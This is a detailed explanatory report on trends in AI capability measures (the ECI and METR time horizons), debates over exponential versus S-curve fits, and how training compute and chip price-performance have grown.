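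The early date may be a product of the method. The earlier analysis fitted two line segments that had to meet, while the newer one fits two separate lines. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models starts almost five points above the other. Connected segments cannot reproduce such a jump, so they have to start rising earlier to reach the higher level. The newer line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the other in February 2024, before any reasoning model existed. The April date is therefore compatible with a sudden change in September.

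The pace may have increased again since. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported a record ECI of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That was at the upper edge of the 90% prediction interval of the trend line from September, which was at 168 for that date, with an interval of about 164 to 174. But until at least mid-August, the best score was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June, below the trend line, which had reached 164.5. One high score after a slow summer is weak evidence for a new trend, especially since Epoch AI keeps refitting the index.

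METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses evidence from inside Anthropic to assess how much AI speeds up the company's research. Its central estimate, as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

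Anthropic's public scores give a similar ratio. The company's best ECI score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or 13 points a year, and then to 174 by November 2026, or 24 points a year. This comparison is rough and covers only a few models, but a lasting change should soon be visible, because Ho and colleagues' method, when tested in simulations, reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

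### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data fit a coming plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They took 15 models that had set records between 2019 and November 2025 and fitted an S-curve to their horizons:

$$h(d) = \frac{C}{1 + e^{-(d - d_0)/s}}$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $C$ is the ceiling, and $s$ measures how gradual the rise is. $d_0$ is the date of the inflection point, where growth in minutes per year is fastest and the horizon has reached half the ceiling. Ge and colleagues estimated it at June 6, 2025, so the steepest part of the curve had already passed. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

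These errors are a poor basis for choosing between the curves because they are measured in units of time rather than on a logarithmic scale. METR measured a horizon of about five minutes for GPT-4 and about 160 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in the data. If a curve is 20% too low for both, it misses GPT-4 by one minute and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 32 minutes. Once squared, the larger error counts about a thousand times as much, whereas the two would count equally on a logarithmic scale.

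A few recent models therefore determine almost the whole S-curve. Fitting it to METR's published horizons gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than a minute. That is too low by a factor of at least five, but a miss of about five minutes adds little to the total error. METR instead fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where early models count as much as late ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair. They also note that they tested their curves on the same data they had fitted them to, and that their curves have more adjustable parameters than METR's.

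Later measurements are a better test of the S-curve. The horizon was about 100 minutes in June 2025, so the curve's ceiling is about 200 minutes. METR had already estimated a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but Ge and colleagues did not include that model. The estimate's confidence interval was wide enough to contain the ceiling.

A plateau at three hours is no longer plausible. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added two weeks after the preprint appeared, starts at 5.3 hours, above the ceiling. The change of tasks cannot easily explain the difference, because METR's new tasks raised no model's estimate by more than 55%, and a ceiling 55% higher would still be slightly below 5.3 hours.

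### A plateau in two parts

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more detailed model, which gives a reason why growth might end. It multiplies a base ability $b$, which comes from larger models and better data, by a gain from reasoning $r$:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b\,(1 + \gamma_2\, r)$$

Both $b$ and $r$ follow S-curves over time, the two $\gamma$ values are constants, and $r$ applies only to reasoning models. When base ability levels off, gains from reasoning can keep the product growing, so the horizon can look exponential for longer than either part does. In the paper's fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The horizon would then level off unless researchers found another advance as important as reasoning.

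The argument is plausible in general, since many technologies have grown through a series of separate inventions. Ge and colleagues prove a related result, that a product of several equally steep S-curves grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection point. But growth in that idealized case is fastest at the start and slows each time another curve levels off. Growth in METR's measurements sped up in 2024, and the fitted model can reproduce this only because it adds reasoning as a new curve partway through.

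The two-part model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, so results from AI models released before then could not show which was more accurate. The best evidence since then is GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about a work week, or 40 hours. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about twice that, and even further above the plateau that the two-part model predicted from the summer. The exact gap is uncertain because METR changed its tasks in between and the 40-hour figure comes from news reports, but the result still contradicts the two-part model's forecast.

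METR's own answer to proposals of this kind is that growth has shown no sign of slowing, and that small differences in data from the early part of an S-curve can produce wildly different ceilings. One can work out how little the data reveal. On an S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the horizon has reached:

$$\text{growth rate} = \frac{1}{s}\left(1 - \frac{h}{C}\right)$$

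When the horizon is at a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 10% lower than at the beginning. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 extends about 20% to either side of the central estimate, which is too wide to detect that slowdown, even though the horizon would have only a little more than three doublings left. METR's reply is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it does not show that there is none.

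### The problem of units

Comparing the ECI with the time horizon shows how closely they agree. The horizons here are from METR's newer set of tasks.

| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 60 minutes | 4.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 121 minutes | 5.1 |
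| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 minutes | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | about 12 hours | 7.7 |

Over the whole period, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about four ECI points. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles every three to four months, close to METR's recent estimates. A gain of six points a year means it doubles every eight months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months.

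The straight line is partly a result of how the ECI works. As with Elo ratings, each equal step on the index multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The same progress would therefore look exponential on a chart of the odds and S-shaped on a chart of the percentage solved on a fixed test. All three charts would rank the models in the same order, and the scores don't determine which one shows the true amount of progress.

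Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the measured pace of progress depends on the unit. Anthropic released it two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and the estimated time horizon rose from about five hours to twelve. Measured in hours, this single update was a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. On the ECI, the gain was five points, or about four months of progress at the usual pace. The ECI figure is closer to most people's intuition, but intuition is weak evidence for choosing a unit. The extra hours may be what matters most to a company that wants to hand over whole projects.

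Equal multiples of human time are not equally hard for AI to achieve, even though human time seems a more natural unit than an index with arbitrary points. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

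Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that, like the ECI, is not measured in hours. After rescaling, it was almost identical to the logarithm of METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. METR's chart may therefore be closer to a chart of test-taking ability expressed in hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, since their calculation does not use release dates. They warn that the link between human time and difficulty could change for tasks longer than a day. If week-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, a small gain in ability will greatly increase the horizon.

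The 2024 speed-up appears on both the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon, so the choice of units is unlikely to explain it, but the choice of tests might explain part of it. Many newer benchmarks consist of mathematics and programming problems, which suit reasoning models, so an index that includes more of these benchmarks will rise faster when such models appear. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives this explanation some support.

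High scores also do not translate directly into useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Questions about specific tasks are easier to answer than questions about the shape of progress because they don't require a general unit of ability. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, which is about two doublings from a horizon of 40 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI agents will complete half of METR's month-long tasks about seven months after GPT-6 Astra. At the original pace of seven months per doubling, that will take a little over a year.

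## How fast has training compute grown, and is the growth exponential?

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since about 2010, doubling every five to six months. Before then, it doubled about every 20 months. A simple exponential fits the training compute of notable models since 2010 about as well as any other curve researchers have tried, but the largest training runs grew faster until about 2018 than they have since. Published doubling times range from 3.4 months to more than two years, mainly because researchers studied different models over different periods.

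### Estimating the compute of one model

Developers rarely publish a total, so researchers usually rely on the two methods already shown for AlexNet. If they know the network's design, they can count its operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills its database of AI models, gives a rule for transformer language models:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is training compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes in training, counting repeats. The factor of 6 comes from the same count as for AlexNet, two FLOP per parameter per token, which the backward pass triples.

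If researchers know only the hardware, they multiply four numbers:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{training time} \times \text{top speed per chip} \times \text{utilization}$$

Utilization is the share of the chips' top speed that they reach in practice. It is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, has the figures for both methods for VGG, an image recognizer that University of Oxford researchers published in 2014:

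- From the network: 1.2 million images × 74 passes × 16 billion multiply-and-add steps × 6 FLOP = 8.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP.
- From the hardware: 4 graphics cards × 15 days × 5.1 trillion FLOP per second × 33% utilization = 8.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP.

Such close agreement is partly luck, because the 33% is an assumption. Epoch AI lists the two versions of VGG at 1.1 and 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which is 30% to 40% higher.

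Neither method works well for many current models, because their developers keep both the design and the hardware secret. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, relies on secondhand reports about the chips and the training time. Epoch AI rates it as speculative, meaning the true value could be 31 times higher or lower. For some other models, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, using curves fitted to the scores of models with known compute. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but the errors can be larger. In mid-2025, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and its later figure is 2.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

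If the compute estimate for the last model in a trend is three times too high, the annual growth factor will be about 12% too high over ten years and 73% too high over two. For models from February 2022 to May 2024 alone, Epoch AI found that training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

### Why the estimates disagree

Amodei and Hernandez collected 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017, training compute rose more than 300,000-fold, and the best-fitting line had a doubling time of 3.4 months. In 2019, OpenAI added older systems and found that compute had doubled about every two years between 1959 and 2012, matching Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double every two years.

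Alex Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) concluded that the fast trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled since 2018, after doubling about ten times in the three years before that. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took only 1.5 times as much compute to train as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on OpenAI's trend line would have required a model trained with about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3.

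Sevilla and colleagues had far more data, with 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. They identified the change of pace around 2010 and a group of very large models that began with AlphaGo in late 2015. These models initially used about a hundred times as much training compute as the rest, and that amount doubled every ten months. In 2024, Epoch AI updated the analysis with three times as many estimates.

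| Source | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 large systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Lyzhov | Largest single run | 2018–2020 | over 24 months | under 1.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems | 1952–2009 | 21 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems | 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Very large systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
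| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at release | 2010–2024 | 5.0 months | 5.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Five largest language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

Much of the gap between OpenAI's estimate and the later ones comes from the different periods they cover. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the years from AlexNet to the end of 2017, the doubling time was 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. The doubling time was 4.5 months for the years after that and 5.7 months for the whole period. Growth was faster within each part than over the whole because the fitted line for the later systems starts at 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, a twentieth of the value at which the earlier line ends. The later sample probably includes more small projects.

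Sevilla and colleagues thought that either a single trend had slowed after 2017, or the very large models had split off into a separate trend and OpenAI had combined the two. They preferred the second explanation because companies had suddenly begun to spend far more on a few flagship projects. But they had picked out the very large models by eye, then chosen a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection, and they said they weren't confident in the distinction. Epoch AI has since replaced it with a simpler rule that defines a frontier model as one that was among the top ten in training compute when it was released.

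The start date matters much more for language models than for the field as a whole. Beginning in 2012 instead of 2010 changes Sevilla and colleagues' doubling time for the whole field only from 5.6 to 5.7 months. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017, when the transformer appeared, and May 2024. Early language models were small compared with the largest game and vision systems, so they could grow faster until they caught up. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when GPT-3 reached the frontier.

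Which models are included also affects the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if its paper has more than 1,000 citations, or if the model set a record on a recognized benchmark, is historically important, or has many users. Such models tend to be large and recent, and Sevilla and colleagues note that including more of them lengthens the estimated doubling time. Missing data could bias the estimate in either direction. According to Our World in Data, about half of Epoch AI's 1,102 notable models have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

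### The AlphaGo outliers

Two Go programs from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, have had an outsized effect on these estimates. They learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves and adjusts itself according to the results. Most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase implies about 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, far more than for other systems of the time. OpenAI's trend line is therefore too steep because it ends with AlphaGo Zero, and Lyzhov's is too flat because it starts there.

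In 2024, Epoch AI left both programs out of its main analysis of frontier models. Including them lowered the estimate of recent growth from 4.2x to 3.3x per year when the fitted line could change slope but not jump. When the line could also jump, the estimate was 4.4x per year with both programs included.

The outliers may have been smaller than they appeared. In a later table, Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, about 1/200 of OpenAI's figure. Epoch AI gives no reason, but leaving out the simulated games could explain the difference. With the new figure, compute doubled every 5.8 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, rather than every 3.3 months.

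OpenAI may still have been right about the largest runs in those years. The same table lists 6.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP for the translation system that Google introduced in September 2016, which is 14,000 times as much as AlexNet four years earlier. That is growth of about 11 times a year, the same rate OpenAI found, without including any Go program. This figure is also uncertain. OpenAI's own estimate for the system was almost the same, but it included a rough factor of 32 because Google had trained the production version on much more data than the version in the paper. Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to record-setting models because a few unusual projects can determine the result.

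### Testing four curves

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis compared four curves: a simple exponential, an exponential whose growth rate changes at some date, one that can also jump up or down at that date, and a hyperbola.

More flexible curves always fit past data at least as well, so Epoch AI used the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which penalizes them:

$$\text{BIC} = p \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L}$$

Here $p$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the curve, $n$ is the number of AI models, and $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the curve. A lower score is better, and statisticians usually treat a difference of ten points as very strong evidence. Epoch AI also drew 1,000 random samples from its data, with repeats allowed, and counted how often each curve beat the simple exponential. The frontier results here exclude the two AlphaGo programs.

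| Curve | BIC, notable models | Beat the simple exponential | BIC, frontier models | Beat the simple exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 1,351.9 | – | 222.4 | – |
| Kinked | 1,358.1 | 42% | 201.5 | 100% |
| Kinked with a jump | 1,361.3 | 46% | 203.2 | 100% |
| Hyperbola | 1,354.5 | 24% | 261.6 | 0% |

For notable models, the simple exponential had the best score, but not by enough to rule out the others. When Epoch AI fitted the curves to part of the data and predicted the rest, all four had almost the same error, with the hyperbola's slightly lower. The estimated date of the kink could be anywhere from November 2013 to October 2023, which suggests that the data contain no clear break. Epoch AI concluded that no alternative was robustly better than the simple exponential, though it could not exclude an acceleration.

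The scatter around the trend line makes small changes in the growth rate hard to see. In March 2023, GPT-4 and an image generator called DiT-XL/2 came out within two weeks of each other, and GPT-4 took about 35,000 times as much compute to train. In Epoch AI's later fit to 428 notable models, publication date explained 60% of the variation in compute. That fit gave a growth rate of 4.7 times a year, compared with 4.1 in the 2024 analysis and 4.3 in Our World in Data's December 2026 summary.

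The result is much clearer for the largest training runs. The hyperbola fit worst, and both kinked curves fit better than the simple exponential in every sample. Growth slowed to 4.2 times a year around January 2018 (the interval for this date is October 2016 to August 2019) and has been exponential since. This is good evidence against a steady acceleration since 2010, although compute has grown much faster since 2010 than in the decades before.

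### The compute overhang

Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is a "compute overhang", meaning that experiments in the early 2010s were small compared with the computing power already available. AlexNet ran on two graphics cards, and once researchers saw that larger networks worked better, they could quickly move to dozens or hundreds. Beyond about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain. Epoch AI says it is not confident in this account, and that the slowdown itself looks different depending on how outliers are treated and which type of curve is fitted.

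Its later table gives the idea some support. The record in that table was 6.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in September 2016, and no model passed 10<sup>22</sup> until September 2019. GPT-3 then reached 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> in May 2020. If developers needed time to build bigger clusters, one would expect a pause just below the proposed threshold, followed by a jump. But the pause appears only with the new, lower figures for the AlphaGo programs, and the table includes only systems whose compute Epoch AI could estimate.

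According to OpenAI, most results before 2014 used one to eight graphics chips because few researchers had the infrastructure for more. Between 2014 and 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 chips, and adding more brought diminishing returns until new training methods could use more of them at once. Better methods may therefore explain part of the fast growth that Epoch AI attributes to an overhang of idle hardware.

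Sevilla and colleagues listed other possible causes of slower growth among the very large models: the global chip shortage, the difficulty of splitting a model across many chips, limited budgets, and large models that companies kept secret. The shortage began in 2020, so it can't have started a slowdown in 2018. The engineering and budget problems fit the overhang account well, because they become serious only once a project outgrows the available hardware.

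### How well extrapolations have worked

In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez warned against being confident that the 3.4-month doubling trend would end soon. They pointed out that the hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Ryan Carey was more skeptical. According to *On AI and Compute*, he noted that computing power per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in the largest runs, so companies had to keep raising their budgets. AI Impacts mentions that Carey expected the trend to reach physical and financial limits within the decade.

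Carey was right. If the hardware for a run costs $5 million and that cost doubles every 3.4 months, it reaches $1 trillion after five years, in 2023. Cheaper chips would have delayed this only slightly. Extending the trend from AlphaGo Zero's original figure to July 2025 gives a predicted run of about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. The largest known run by then was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the prediction was too high by a factor of about 45,000.

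Lyzhov was right that the old trend had ended, but compute for the largest training runs did not stay nearly flat. GPT-4 took almost 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3 had less than three years earlier, which is growth of 4.5 times a year.

Epoch AI checked its estimate of training compute growth by extrapolating from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The table repeats this calculation with exact release dates and adds two newer models.

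| Model | Release | Predicted at 4× a year | Predicted at 5× a year | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
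| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 7.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The first two rows are a weak test, because Epoch AI already knew both results when it settled on four to five times a year. With only the data from before GPT-3, it would have chosen a rate between 3.2 (all notable models) and 6.9 (frontier models) times a year. Those rates imply between 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4, a range that includes the actual estimate but is too wide to be very informative. Grok 4 is a fairer test, and its training compute fell within the range predicted for it.

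OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the largest known training run as of December 2026, according to Our World in Data, but it used only between an eighth and a half of the predicted compute. The record less than doubled in the 14 months after Grok 4, while growth of five times a year would have raised it more than sixfold. Part of the gap arises because the prediction starts from GPT-3, which was unusually large for its time. GPT-3 used nearly three times the compute of the next-largest language model in Epoch AI's table, so extrapolating from it gives high predictions. Training compute for the five largest language models together still follows a trend of fivefold annual growth since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times a year, according to Epoch AI. One record is not enough to establish a slowdown, especially when so many leading models have no compute estimate.

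### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, each main version of GPT took about 100 times as much compute to train as the previous one. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to continue the pattern. But OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

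Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how companies train their models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, developers train it further, for example to follow instructions or solve problems step by step. Most earlier language models received about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. The methods behind reasoning models made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, the pre-training a model needs falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million.

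This explains why a smaller run could produce a better model, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI infers from outside the company that OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training on that scale requires many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, both of which take longer with a larger model, and Anthropic's models were already ahead at programming. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to run.

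Epoch AI did not expect the savings to last. By one estimate, companies were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and further increases would then noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra took about 4.5 times as much, close to the 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP that the old pattern had implied for GPT-5 a year earlier.

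The figures for GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 also cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because the company's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. It is also harder to say what belongs to a run when a large model generates the training data for a smaller one, because one could count the large model's training too. The same choice arises with AlphaGo Zero's simulated games.

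The largest model is often not the best one. xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a week apart in February 2025, and Grok 3 used about ten times as much training compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, although the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing much faster.

A modest record also does not mean that companies lacked the hardware for larger runs. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculated how many models like GPT-4 a single site could train in a month. At that rate, the largest data center of December 2025 could have completed a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in a little over two months.

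## How much of the compute growth came from better chips and how much from more spending?

About three quarters of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from spending more on each training run, and about a quarter from chips that do more work per dollar. Companies spent the extra money on running more chips at once and running them for longer. The split is approximate because estimates of growth in the cost of the largest runs range from 2.4 to 3.5 times a year. Growth in run length will probably end first, perhaps in 2027.

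### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Epoch AI split the growth into the top speed of the chips, the number of chips and the length of the training run. It fitted an exponential trend to each, using 63 models from 2018 onwards that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The ranges in the table contain the middle 80% of results from 500 random resamples of the data.

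| Factor | Growth per year | 80% range | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 0.344 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 0.525 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 0.425 | 33% |
| Product of all three | 3.65× | | 1.294 | |

The factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the total. The number of chips accounts for 0.525/1.294, or 41%. If the other two factors stay at their central values, the 80% range for the number of chips puts its share between 35% and 46%. Among the five largest models rather than the top ten, its share was 48%.

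Multiplying the three factors gives growth of 3.65 times a year. This is lower than the 4.17 that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data for one or two of the factors. For models with data on all three, the figure was 4.27. Utilization may also have risen by a factor of 1.1 a year, which would account for about 7% of the growth, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models had a utilization estimate.

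Data on supercomputers show a more even split between chip speed and chip numbers than data on models do. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the investment firm Bond that uses Epoch AI's data, finds that the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6 times a year from 2019 to 2025. Together they increased computing power 2.6 times a year, close to the 2.4 that the first two rows of the table imply.

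### What made the chips faster

Moore's law, a doubling every two years, amounts to growth of 41% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the speed of AI chips at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic had doubled at roughly that pace, every 2.3 years. Switching to lower-precision arithmetic produced larger gains.

Epoch AI lists the top speed of Nvidia's V100 chip, from 2017, at 16 trillion FLOP per second for 32-bit numbers and 31 trillion for 16-bit numbers, which need half the memory and smaller circuits. Shorter numbers are rounded more coarsely, but neural networks tolerate a good deal of rounding. The V100 also had a new type of unit for multiplying matrices, called a Tensor Core, which did 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, compared with one for an ordinary core. Tensor Cores raised the chip's top speed to about 120 trillion FLOP per second, almost eight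 times its speed with 32-bit arithmetic. That gain would have taken about seven years at the older pace.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 Nvidia chips from 2007 to 2025 and found that 16-bit speed had grown 62% a year. Over 18 years, that is about 6,000-fold growth, compared with 500-fold under Moore's law. Epoch AI's figure for 16-bit speed is only 36% a year. It covers chips from many manufacturers and treats matrix units as a separate series, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues join them to the earlier speeds of ordinary cores. The joined series better describes the speed gains Nvidia's customers got, but it is a worse guide to future growth because the switch to matrix units can happen only once.

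Del Sozzo and colleagues make a similar objection to "Huang's law", Nvidia's observation that its chips became 1,000 times faster at AI work between 2016 and 2024. The 2016 speed is for 16-bit numbers, while the 2024 speed is for 4-bit numbers and uses a shortcut that works only when half the entries in a matrix are zero. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, and so does the shortcut, so these changes account for a factor of about eight. The remaining 130-fold gain is still 84% a year, but it includes the effect of introducing Tensor Cores.

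This one-time gain also affects the three-way split. When Epoch AI started its analysis in 2017 instead of 2018, it found that chip speed grew 1.6 times a year rather than 1.4, probably because some of the 2017 models ran on chips without matrix units.

Part of the gain in speed came from larger chips that use more power. Nvidia's best chip of 2007 was rated at 171 watts, and its best of 2025 at 1,100 watts. By 2024 the chips were nearly as large as manufacturing equipment can print, so Nvidia began joining two pieces of silicon into one processor.

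Memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which memory delivers data to the processor) improved more slowly, doubling about every 3.3 years, while the speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.4 years. In 2016 Nvidia adopted a type of memory with a much wider connection, which raised the highest bandwidth from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second. Even so, the ratio of 16-bit speed to bandwidth has risen by about a third every year, so it has become harder to deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

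Large models also need fast links between chips, because they do not fit into one chip's memory and the chips must exchange intermediate results. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other chips, seven times as much as over a standard connection. Better links don't raise a chip's listed speed, but they let developers use thousands of chips in one run without losing most of the speed that the extra chips add. Some of the 41% share for "more chips" is therefore due to better hardware.

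### How much computing power a dollar buys

Faster chips usually cost more, so performance per dollar grows more slowly than performance. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, delivers about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 at about 5.5 times the P100's inflation-adjusted launch price. A dollar therefore buys 37 times as much performance, an increase of just under 50% a year.

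Average price-performance across all AI chips sold since 2023 has grown at about the same rate. Epoch AI divided the combined computing power of each quarter's chips by what buyers spent on them, and found that this ratio grew 49% a year between early 2023 and late 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Its measure of computing power multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so switching to shorter numbers does not by itself count as progress.

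Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year. A chip's top speed stays the same as long as Nvidia sells it, and its price falls slowly. The H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. In the second quarter of 2024, the H100 and the closely related H200 still made up 70% of spending. Another 10% went to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. It offered only a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, rose from 20% of spending at the end of 2024 to 79% a year later. Blackwell's GB300 offers 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar.

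A trend over only three years depends heavily on when the new generation of chips arrived. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure of 41% a year since 2007, for 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia chips, is a useful check, although they lacked prices for about a third of the chips. Profit margins also affect the average. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer almost six times the H100's performance per dollar, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit.

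### Checking the growth in spending

Any change in utilization multiplies the growth that comes from spending and price-performance:

$$\text{compute} = \text{spending} \times \text{price-performance} \times \text{utilization}$$

With compute for the largest language models growing fivefold a year, price-performance improving 1.49-fold and utilization constant, spending per run must have grown about 3.4-fold a year (5/1.49). That is close to the 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs that Epoch AI reports. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 75% of the growth in compute and price-performance for 25%. The three-way split gives almost the same result if more chips and longer runs count as spending (73%) and faster chips count as better hardware (27%).

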